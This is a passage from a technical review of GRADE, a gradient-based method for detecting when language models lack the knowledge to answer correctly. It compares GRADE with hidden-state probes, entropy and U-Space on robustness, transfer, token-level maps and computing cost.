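| Gemma 2 9B | 0.782 | 0.534 | 0.750 | 0.768 |

Align-P can hardly be more accurate than a detector that always gives the more common label, because its AUROC is so close to chance. That label therefore probably covers at least three quarters of these questions, and always giving it would have been more accurate than using GRADE.

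GRADE's scores are still informative on MMLU, where its AUROC is between 0.69 and 0.84. But relying on its classifications at the standard cut-off of 0.5 would probably lead to more mistakes than ignoring the detector. Reporting the share of answerable questions in each set would make the accuracy figures much easier to interpret.

#### The high scores in mathematics

GRADE-pos reaches its highest AUROC on MATH, at 0.921 to 0.962 for the three models, even though a missing fact rarely explains a wrong solution to a competition problem. The scores may be high because wrong solutions in mathematics often look different from right ones. A wrong solution may be longer, contain more steps or break off before reaching a result. In the test by Villuri and colleagues, visible features like these predicted errors better than hidden states did.

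The entropy results also suggest that solution length alone might do nearly as well as GRADE-pos, because total entropy depends heavily on length. With Gemma 2 9B, entropy has an AUROC of 0.79 on GSM8K, slightly above GRADE-pre, and 0.75 on MATH. Wang and colleagues don't include a classifier that uses only the length and number of steps, which would show how much GRADE-pos adds.

Such a classifier would be the minimum baseline. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) used a stronger one to test hidden states from Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. It combined the wording of the question and answer, surface features, token probabilities and agreement across samples. When the models had to recall cybersecurity identifiers, adding hidden states to this baseline raised the AUROC by only 0.002 to 0.004, partly because the baseline was already close to perfect. On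 multiple-choice questions, the gain was 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama, though Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the baseline included the full response. Repeating the experiment with GRADE's rank ratios in place of hidden states would measure how much the backward pass contributes to error detection.

### Reworded questions

To test whether GRADE depends on the wording of a question, Wang and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen3-30B, rephrase every question. They told it to keep the meaning and the names. They then kept only the pairs in which rewording didn't change whether the model under test succeeded, and measured how much each detector's performance changed. The figures below are percentages of the original score, first for accuracy and then for AUROC:

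| Detector | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Confidence | 21.7 / 4.0 | 3.9 / 2.1 | 3.8 / 0.4 | 3.3 / 2.0 | 16.2 / 1.8 | 21.7 / 20.5 |
| Align-P | 7.5 / 3.6 | 15.8 / 17.3 | 4.2 / 5.9 | 11.9 / 27.6 | 0.7 / 2.3 | 9.3 / 42.0 |
| GRADE-pre | 6.5 / 3.0 | 6.1 / 10.1 | 3.1 / 8.3 | 0.4 / 1.8 | 0.6 / 1.8 | 8.1 / 6.3 |
| GRADE-pos | 9.6 / 3.7 | 5.2 / 4.7 | 3.2 / 3.3 | 2.6 / 1.7 | 0.5 / 1.2 | 7.4 / 3.5 |

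Align-P's AUROC is the least stable, changing by 16.5 percent on average, compared with 3.0 percent for GRADE-pos and 5.2 percent for GRADE-pre. This supports the objection to hidden-state probes in the case of Align-P.

Align-P's instability doesn't support a general objection to hidden states, because Internal Confidence also uses them and its AUROC changes by only 5.1 percent on average. Most of that change comes from MATH, and without that set the average falls to 2.1 percent, lower than for either version of GRADE. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, Internal Confidence is also steadier than both versions. It has no trained classifier, so it can't pick up accidental patterns from labelled questions. Align-P may be unstable because its classifier is trained on 4,096 numbers per question, and GRADE may be steadier because its classifier receives only about 32. Training Align-P on a heavily compressed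 hidden state would test this explanation.

When questions from Natural Questions are reworded, Internal Confidence's accuracy changes by 21.7 percent but its AUROC by only 4.0 percent. This can happen if rewording moves most scores up or down together, which leaves their order almost intact but pushes many of them across the cut-off. Anyone using the method would have to choose a new cut-off for each style of question. GRADE's accuracy varies less, by 4 to 5 percent on average.

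#### Percentages of an AUROC

A relative change in AUROC is hard to interpret because random guessing already scores 0.5. A fall from 0.90 to 0.81 is a 10 percent drop, but it removes more than a fifth of the detector's advantage over guessing. A detector that falls from 0.52 to 0.50 loses its entire advantage, even though its AUROC drops by only about 4 percent.

Wang and colleagues describe Align-P's 27.6 percent change on MMLU as severe degradation, but its AUROC was already near chance before the rewording, between 0.476 and 0.534. A drop of that size would leave it between 0.34 and 0.39, so more often than not it would rank a question the model gets wrong above one it gets right. A detector with no information should stay near 0.5 whatever the wording. The percentage alone doesn't show whether the set of reworded questions was small enough for large random swings, or the probe had learned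 a feature whose relation to correctness reversed when the wording changed.

The 42.0 percent fall on MATH is more serious where the probe had worked well before. For example, Align-P started with an AUROC of 0.797 on Qwen2.5 7B, and a fall of that size would take it below chance. The AUROCs before and after the input change, with their confidence intervals, would be more useful than a ratio.

#### What the rewording test controls

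Keeping only pairs where the model answers both versions of a question correctly or both wrongly ensures that the correct verdict is the same for each version. If a model answers the original correctly and the reworded version wrongly, a good detector should change its score, and counting that change as instability would penalise it for being right.

But the pairs Wang and colleagues removed are also the hardest ones, and they would show whether a detector can catch a failure caused by new wording. Without them, a detector could score perfectly on the test and still miss every case in which rewording changes whether the model is right. Simhi and colleagues found that changing the prompt can make a model fail. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which tested Qwen2.5 7B on the rules and scoring of a game, rewording changed the model's answer to 12 of 41 questions, and for 3 of those it changed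 whether the answer was right.

Stable scores under rewording also don't show that a detector measures knowledge. A detector that looked only at the names in a question and gave low scores to obscure ones would not change its scores at all, because the rewording keeps all names. GRADE's result is therefore evidence against dependence on exact wording, but the detector could still be tracking a question's difficulty.

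Wang and colleagues also didn't vary style much, since an instruction to paraphrase accurately will usually produce another neutral question of similar length. A stronger test would deliberately vary style and length, for example by asking the same question in a few words, in a long, formal paragraph and in slang. For GRADE-pos, it would also vary how the answer is written without changing the fact.

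*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an experiment of this second kind on hidden-state probes. It used templates to write each right or wrong answer in five ways, trained a probe on the original answers, and tested it on the reworded answers to new questions. The AUROC was 0.926, a drop of 7.2 percent. Templates cover only a small part of what people mean by style, but the result suggests that some hidden-state probes still work when the style of the answer changes.

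### Longer prompts and retrieved documents

Wang and colleagues criticise length more directly than any other surface feature, so the tests that change it matter more for their argument than the average scores. They trained detectors on short inputs and tested them on long ones, and vice versa. They also trained detectors on prompts with a retrieved document and tested them on prompts without one, and vice versa. GRADE had the higher AUROC in 10 of the 12 comparisons.

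If the two detectors were equally good and the comparisons were independent, a given detector would win at least 10 of the 12 about 2 percent of the time. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because they share models and questions, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The comparisons are still the best support for the claim that dividing one rank by another makes a detector less sensitive to length.

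However, AUROC can hide a common kind of failure here. Suppose adding a document lowers every score by 0.3. The AUROC among prompts with documents stays the same, but an application that kept its old cut-off would flag many questions that the model could answer. Accuracy at the old cut-off would reveal this, as would the AUROC on a mixture of prompts with and without documents. The mixture is also closer to real use, since a search system adds documents to only some prompts.

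Adding documents also changes what the label means. For the three factual question sets, Wang and colleagues used a retrieval program to find the most relevant passage and placed it before the question. If the passage contains the answer, a model can copy it, and the question then counts as answerable even if the model never learned the fact. If the passage is irrelevant or misleading, a model may get the question wrong when it could have answered correctly from memory.

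A detector that transfers well between the two conditions therefore tracks whether the model will answer correctly with the information it has, rather than what the model learned in training. A perfect detector of stored knowledge would do badly on some of the prompts with documents. Predicting whether the answer will be correct is useful for deciding whether to search again or pass the question to a person.

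Wang and colleagues could test whether the detector responds to missing information or to input length by running it on the same question with a relevant passage, an irrelevant passage of equal length and no passage. If it detects missing information, its output should change mainly when the relevant passage is added, whereas if it detects length, both passages should change its output in the same way.

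### Transfer between question sets

Wang and colleagues also trained each detector on one question set and tested it on another. GRADE-pos transferred best, including between simple factual questions and problems that need several steps. GRADE-pre and Align-P lost considerable accuracy even between TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which both mostly ask for a single fact.

This result is a problem for GRADE-pre, which had its best scores on these two sets. A gradient pattern that shows a missing fact in one set of trivia questions should show it in another, so part of what the classifier learned must be specific to its training set. That part could be the form of the questions, since trivia enthusiasts wrote one set and search engine users wrote the other.

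Accuracy could also fall on a new dataset because the share of questions that the model can answer is different. If 70 percent of the training questions are answerable, a classifier learns to lean towards "answerable". On a set where only 30 percent are, its accuracy will fall even if it still ranks the questions well. Wang and colleagues report the transfer results as accuracies, which combine this effect with any decline in ranking. The AUROC for the same transfers would separate the two.

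They say GRADE-pos transfers better because gradients along the answer capture how the required knowledge builds up. A simpler explanation is that GRADE-pos takes the answer as input and the other two detectors don't. Adding the answer also improved the hidden-state probes of Bhatnagar and colleagues, on the same question sets and on new ones. Showing that the gradients are responsible would require GRADE-pos to transfer better than a hidden-state probe given the same answer, such as SAPLMA.

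Detectors that learn from labelled examples often transfer poorly. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found that detectors trained in one domain don't generalise to others. Even GRADE-pos should probably be trained on questions from the intended application.

#### Using one layer or all of them

Wang and colleagues also checked whether GRADE needs its trained classifier. They replaced it with a cut-off on a single rank ratio, taken from the middle layer, from the last layer, or as the average over all layers. All three did clearly worse than the classifier on every model and question set. Classifiers trained on only some of the layers generally worked better with later layers than with earlier ones, but training on all layers worked best.

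These results help explain the transfer problem, because a pattern learned from one set of questions may not hold for another.

### Answers that are confidently wrong

In the revised paper, Wang and colleagues add a test on 500 questions to which a model gave the same wrong answer in every sample. GRADE labelled 72.6 percent of these questions unanswerable, Align-P 67.5 percent and entropy 32.8 percent.

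The low figure for entropy is expected, because a model that always repeats its answer usually gives that answer a high probability. The two trained detectors flagged more than twice as many of these questions, so they probably use something other than the uncertainty visible in the output, which is an advantage over sampling.

The comparison between GRADE and Align-P is much less informative. Every question in the set is unanswerable, so a detector can raise its score by labelling more questions "unanswerable", with no penalty for false alarms. A slightly stricter cut-off could close Align-P's 5.1-point gap with GRADE without making Align-P any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

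GRADE's usefulness here depends on how often it also flags correct answers that a model repeats. If it flagged 65 percent of them, the average of its accuracies on right and wrong answers would be 53.8 percent, hardly better than guessing. If it flagged 15 percent, the average would be 78.8 percent, and GRADE would be a valuable detector. Wang and colleagues don't report this false-alarm rate, and it can't be calculated from their overall results, which mix consistent and inconsistent answers.

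The gap is also small for a sample of 500 questions. If the two detectors' errors were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.6 to 10.8 points. Because both detectors were tested on the same questions, a paired comparison could give a narrower interval, but it would require each detector's result on every question.

A better test would combine, say, 250 right and 250 wrong answers that a model repeats every time, matched for subject, answer length and probability. AUROC would then be meaningful, and a detector could not score well by flagging everything. Liew and colleagues' evaluation of EPGS comes closer to this, because it includes both right and wrong answers among those the model repeats. Matching would also help to rule out question difficulty as the explanation for a detector's success, because a detector that flagged every obscure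 question would do well on the 500 errors but badly on correct answers about equally obscure subjects.

### Independent and larger tests

Wang and colleagues have released their code, but as of early December 2026 no other group appears to have published a replication of GRADE. Grad Detect is the closest outside evidence, but it uses the direction of the gradients, not their rank.

Independent tests have changed the ranking of other detectors. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 methods, not including GRADE, using a total of twelve models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Four of its six data sets put the correct answer in the prompt. On one of these, a simple comparison of the answers' wording had an AUROC of 0.98 without any access to the model. On the other two data sets, where the model answered freely, most methods did little better than chance.

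SAPLMA, from 2023, was one of the exceptions. On HaluBench, which covers questions from several fields, it reached about 0.91, as did Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own new hidden-state probe. SAPLMA scored much lower in the GRADE tests, from 0.52 to 0.80. The two results don't conflict, because the models, questions and labels differ. But researchers usually spend more effort on their own method than on the ones they compare it with, and an outside tester would treat both alike.

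None of the 22 methods worked on the last data set, RAGTruth, which contains answers based on retrieved documents. They scored between 0.43 and 0.57, and none did significantly better than chance, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu estimated by shuffling the labels at random. The errors in RAGTruth are statements that the document doesn't support, which is a different failure from not knowing a fact. The result still makes RAGTruth a demanding test for GRADE, whose strongest claim concerns prompts with and without documents.

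It is also unclear whether the GRADE results hold for larger models, since the three models tested date from 2024 and are small compared with current ones. Larger models' mistakes may be harder to detect because, as Tan and colleagues found, more of them are consistent. Newer models also write longer solutions, which makes GRADE-pos slower. At the time per step that Wang and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 8B, 200 steps would add almost 13 seconds. The actual delay would probably be longer, because each backward pass also covers all the earlier steps.

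Kamat and colleagues leave open whether gradient methods work for mixture-of-experts models, and the question is especially difficult for GRADE. Each layer of these models has many MLP blocks, and each token passes through only a few of them, so a block's gradient comes only from the tokens it receives. If the question is short, some blocks will receive only one token, and GRADE's rank ratio for those blocks is exactly 1 whether or not the model knows the answer.

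## Explaining where knowledge is missing, and acting on it

A score for a whole answer can warn a user that something is wrong, but it doesn't show which part. For example, a ten-line solution to a word problem may be right except for one line with a false conversion factor. If a detector could point to that line, a program could look up the factor, and a person checking the answer would know where to start. Wang and colleagues present maps that highlight such parts of an answer as a second use of GRADE.

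### How GRADE maps an answer

For each step of a long solution, GRADE-pos computes the table C_g in every layer, with one row and one column for each token up to the end of the step. The detector reduces the table to a count of directions. For the map, Wang and colleagues add up the numbers in each row instead:

score of token *t* = Σₛ (C_g)ₜₛ

They put the scores from all their samples on one scale. They take a high score to mean that the model needs a large update at that token, and a low score to mean that the token is within the model's knowledge. They don't specify which layer's table they use, or how they combine the scores of a token that appears in the tables of several steps.

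Their case study uses solutions to GSM8K problems. In a correct solution, scores were high mostly on operations such as "multiply" and on the number that followed, then dropped quickly. In a wrong one, they rose at a unit conversion, on words such as "convert" and "ounces", and stayed high. Wang and colleagues call the second pattern a "global epistemic collapse".

### What the row sum measures

As long as the tokens' MLP vectors are linearly independent, C_g equals ΔΔᵀ, the table of dot products between their error signals. The sum of a row is then

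score of token *t* = Δₜ · (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)

or the token's own error signal multiplied by the sum of all the error signals. This has an exact meaning. Imagine adding the same small vector to every token's MLP output, in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Each token's score is proportional to its contribution to the fall in the loss. A real training step would shift the outputs by different amounts, depending on the MLP vectors, which have dropped out of the score.

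A few small cases show how the score behaves:

| Error signals | Scores |
|---|---|
| (2, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) | 8, 8, 1 |
| (20, 0), (20, 0), (0, 10) | 800, 800, 100 |
| (3, 0), (−3, 0) | 0, 0 |
| (3, 0), (3, 0), (−1, 0) | 15, 15, −5 |

The error signals in the second row are ten times as large as those in the first. The rank ratio is the same, but the scores are a hundred times as large. Two answers could therefore get the same result from the detector but have very different maps, so the map doesn't necessarily explain the result.

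In the third row, both tokens have large error signals, but the signals cancel, so both tokens score zero. The last row contains a negative score, but an amount of missing knowledge can't be negative. Using each token's squared error signal (the diagonal of the table) would avoid both problems.

The row sum also depends on length. If ten tokens have the same error signal, each scores ten times as much as it would alone. GRADE's detector divides by the count for the MLP vectors partly to offset length, but the map makes no such correction. A wrong solution with longer steps could score higher for that reason alone.

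One experiment gives some support for building the map from C_g. Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on the gradient's rank without dividing it by the rank of the MLP vectors. It still performed well on the three factual question sets, though usually not as well as with the ratio, so much of the detector's signal seems to come from the gradient. But the classifier used the number of directions in the gradient, which a row sum doesn't measure.

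### What a marked word tells the reader

A token's MLP output can affect only the predictions that come after it. A high score on "multiply" therefore concerns the words that follow, such as the number, not the model's choice to multiply. The last token of a step always scores zero in that step's own table because the loss includes no later tokens.

The map can also miss a false fact. Suppose a model writes that a pound has 12 ounces and gives "12" a probability of 0.99. GRADE-pos treats the model's own answer as the target, so the loss on that token is 0.01 and the token adds almost nothing to the error signals. The map could leave the mistake unmarked and highlight a later sentence where the model gave its words lower probabilities.

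The marks in the correct solution fit this reading. A model has several plausible continuations at operations and results, so a map of the token probabilities might highlight much the same words without a backward pass. Wang and colleagues don't make this comparison.

Even highlighting in the right place doesn't show which fact is missing. If "convert" and "ounces" are highlighted, the model may not know how many ounces are in a pound, but it could also have known the factor and made an arithmetic mistake, or converted units when the problem didn't require it. A few selected examples also can't show how often the highlighting falls near the error.

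### A map that names the kind of uncertainty

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) try to identify the type of uncertainty at each token from the model's hidden states, without needing labelled answers. They start with published lists of words that express doubt or certainty, and sort them into four categories: ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. For each word, they estimate the direction in which moving a hidden state would make the model more likely to produce that word, averaged over ordinary text. They then subtract the average direction of the certainty words from that of the doubt words to get one axis per category. Finally, they make the four axes perpendicular and measure how each token's hidden state aligns with them.

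They also score the whole answer by multiplying the alignment at the marker that ends the model's reasoning by the average token entropy of that reasoning.

Braun and colleagues tested this score on three reasoning models, including Gemma 4 31B, and four question sets, including TriviaQA and MMLU-Pro. To control for length, they sorted the answers into ten groups by number of tokens, calculated the AUROC within each group and averaged the results:

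| Score | AUROC, all answers | AUROC, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| P(True) | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Average token entropy | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| U-Space | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Without the control, counting tokens did better than semantic entropy, which needs ten extra answers. Adding the control brought token counting close to the level of guessing, while the U-Space score's performance fell by only 0.02. The same control would make GRADE's high scores on MATH much easier to interpret.

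In a second test, Braun and colleagues gave Gemma 4 short factual questions and padded its reasoning with up to 20,000 tokens of counting ("1, 2, 3, …"), keeping the answer the same. Scores that add up uncertainty over tokens rose with the padding, and scores that average it fell. The alignment at the end marker changed modestly and then levelled off. However, the full U-Space score multiplies this alignment by an average entropy, so padding would still lower it.

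These results don't validate the map, because the score uses the alignment at only one token. The evidence for the map consists of individual answers. In one, Qwen3.5 was asked whether Hamlet was left-handed and loved Ophelia, and it replied that Shakespeare never specifies his handedness. The map sensibly labelled that part as incompleteness, but it labelled the answer's last word, "her", as general uncertainty, and it is hard to see what is uncertain about that word.

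The method also discards how strongly a token aligns with the four axes and keeps only the proportions. Alignments of (0.01, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0, 0) look identical on the map, so a token with almost no sign of doubt still gets a category. In their longer examples, Braun and colleagues average the readings over ten tokens and highlight the top 10 percent, which always highlights something, even when the model has all the knowledge it needs to answer.

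Unlike GRADE's map, U-Space is supported by evidence from intervening on the model. When Braun and colleagues added one of the four directions to Qwen3.5's hidden states, the model's answers became hesitant even on simple questions. This shows that the directions influence how much doubt the model expresses, but not that the words they highlight in an ordinary answer are the ones where knowledge is missing.

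Incompleteness, the category closest to a knowledge gap, covers both questions that lack necessary information and facts that the model never learned. One of Braun and colleagues' example prompts asks for a shipping charge when the handling fee "was never recorded". The model may know everything it needs to except the fee, which the question should have supplied. A program should ask the user for the fee, but run a search for a fact that the model never learned.

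### Where in the computation to look

Liang and colleagues ask at which stage of a model's computation uncertainty is easiest to detect. They distinguish four stages: the outputs of individual attention heads and MLP blocks, the hidden states, the token probabilities, and the meanings of sampled answers. Each stage is derived from the one before, so a later stage can't contain information about the answer that an earlier one lacks.

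They tested this by training classifiers to predict whether an answer was correct. The first classifier used features based on the meaning of 20 sampled answers, and the others added features from each earlier stage in turn. With Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on TriviaQA, the AUROC rose from 0.871 to 0.884 with token probabilities, 0.908 with hidden states and 0.910 with the outputs of individual components. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, all the internal features together raised the AUROC only from 0.882 to 0.900. These figures pool answers of all lengths, but length matters less here than in mathematics because trivia answers are short.

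Repeated sampling therefore already provided most of the useful information, at least for these classifiers. Hidden states helped most when the model was confident but wrong, which is where sampling is weakest.

The ordering also bears on the claim that gradients reveal something hidden states don't. For a given model, text, loss and target, the forward pass completely determines the gradient. The gradient therefore can't add information that was absent from the forward pass, but it may make that information easier for a small classifier to use.

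These results help in choosing a signal for a detector. They don't show which words in an answer depend on missing knowledge.

### Testing whether a map finds the missing fact

Researchers could test a map of missing knowledge directly by giving the model the fact marked as missing and checking whether it then corrects its answer. HotpotQA suits this test because it includes the supporting facts for each question. A model that fails a two-fact question may know one fact and lack the other, which researchers could check by asking about each separately.

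The test could work as follows:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and gets the question wrong.
2. The researchers find the highlighted words and choose the supporting fact that matches them, without knowing which fact the model lacks.
3. They ask the question again with that fact in the prompt.
4. They repeat this with the other supporting fact, with an unrelated fact of similar length and with no added fact.

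The last condition is necessary because a model sometimes corrects itself on a second attempt. None of the facts should state the final answer, or the model could copy it. A further comparison should choose the fact using the words to which the model gave the lowest probability, because the gradient map would add nothing if that worked as well.

The test would not have to be very large. If a random fact corrected 20 percent of the answers and the highlighted fact corrected 35 percent, about 140 wrong answers in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

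A good result on HotpotQA wouldn't necessarily apply to GSM8K, because supplying a fact can't repair an arithmetic mistake. On GSM8K, researchers could correct the highlighted step, let the model continue from there, and compare the result with what happens when they correct a randomly chosen step.

### From a score to an action

Deciding whether to act on an answer requires only an estimate of how likely the answer is to be wrong and of what each action would cost, not a map of where the model lacks knowledge. Suppose a wrong answer costs a company $10. Passing the question to a person costs $2 and always gives the right answer. A search costs $0.50, corrects 60 percent of wrong answers and makes 5 percent of right answers wrong by retrieving a misleading document.

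If *p* is the probability that the model's answer is wrong, asking a person saves an expected 10*p* − 2 dollars and searching saves an expected 6.5*p* − 1 dollars. The company should use the model's answer when *p* is below about 15 percent, search when it is between 15 and 29 percent, and ask a person when it is higher. These limits require *p* to be calibrated, so a developer would first have to use labelled questions to convert GRADE's scores into probabilities.

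If no search or expert is available, the program can withhold the answer. Braun and colleagues measured the benefit by withholding the most uncertain answers first and averaging the error rate of the rest over all possible cut-offs. Qwen3.5 got about 20 percent of the answers wrong. Its average error rate under this measure was 11.0 percent with the U-Space score, 11.7 percent with average token entropy and 14.8 percent with length, so entropy gave most of the benefit that U-Space did.

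The action that will help depends on why the answer is unreliable. Liang and colleagues list four responses: abstaining, revising an answer that the supplied document may not support, asking the user to clarify an ambiguous question, and reviewing the reasoning. The best practical argument for a map with categories like those of U-Space is that it could help a system choose between these responses. To show that it does, researchers would have to test whether choosing actions by category leads to more correct answers than always taking the same action.

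GRADE-pre and probes on the question can trigger a search before the model writes anything. GRADE-pos and the U-Space score are available only after the model has reasoned, so they can stop a bad answer from reaching the user but can't save the computation used to produce it.

Labelled examples from the intended application can change which detector is best. In tests by Braun and colleagues, a linear hidden-state probe fitted and tuned on 512 labelled answers had an average AUROC of 0.75 to 0.81, depending on the model, on new questions from the same set, compared with 0.66 to 0.74 for the U-Space score. The probe's AUROC fell to between 0.62 and 0.66 on other question sets. A developer who can label a few hundred typical questions should probably start with a probe, while a general-purpose assistant may be better off with a score that needs no labels.

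### Access and computing cost

With most commercial models, outsiders get only the text and sometimes the token probabilities. Probes and U-Space also require the hidden states. GRADE and Grad Detect need the weights and software that can run a backward pass, so in practice only the model's provider or someone running an open-weight model can use them. U-Space needs some backward passes too, but only for a one-time setup per model. Braun and colleagues used 100 short texts for this setup on one of their three models.

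The first four costs below come from their measurements on Gemma 4 31B with MMLU-Pro, and exclude the time to generate the original answer:

| Method | Extra work for each question | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy | Almost none | Under 0.001 seconds |
| U-Space | Almost none | Under 0.001 seconds |
| P(True) | One more forward pass | 0.3 seconds |
| Semantic entropy | Ten more answers | At least 55.6 seconds |
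| GRADE-pos | One backward pass per step | 0.05 to 0.12 seconds per step |
| Grad Detect | One forward and one backward pass | 1.5 to 2 times inference time |

The last two rows come from smaller models and use different baselines. Wang and colleagues report that GRADE adds at most 2.6 percent to the time and 20.9 percent to the memory for each reasoning step, compared with the standard forward pass. The time figure is surprisingly low, because a backward pass normally takes about as long as a forward pass over the same text, or longer.

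The percentages imply that the baseline must be something longer. For Llama 3.1 8B, 0.063 seconds is 2.2 percent of about 2.9 seconds, and for Gemma 2 9B, 0.116 seconds is 2.6 percent of about 4.5 seconds. Those times would be consistent with generating text one token at a time. If the baseline is the time to generate one step, GRADE adds about 2 percent regardless of the number of steps. If it is the time to generate the whole solution, ten steps would add 22 percent for Llama.

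The memory baseline works out to about 16 to 20 gigabytes, roughly the size of the models' weights, so the 20.9 percent probably applies to a single question. A backward pass needs intermediate results that ordinary generation can discard, and these take more memory as the text gets longer. The extra memory would be much larger for a service that processes many questions at once.

Kamat and colleagues report that Grad Detect takes 1.5 to 2 times as long as generating a single answer. The other method adds only 2.6 percent, but factual answers are often short, so even a quick backward pass can be a large share of the total time. Grad Detect also uses a fixed reply of one or a few words, so the compute it needs doesn't grow with the number of reasoning steps. A fair comparison would require running both methods on the same model, hardware and questions, and reporting the total time per question.

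A developer could save compute by running a gradient method only on answers with low token entropy, where the model is confident. Entropy can already flag the uncertain answers, but it misses confident errors, so a second signal could be most useful there. This would help only if the gradient method can tell confident errors from confident correct answers.
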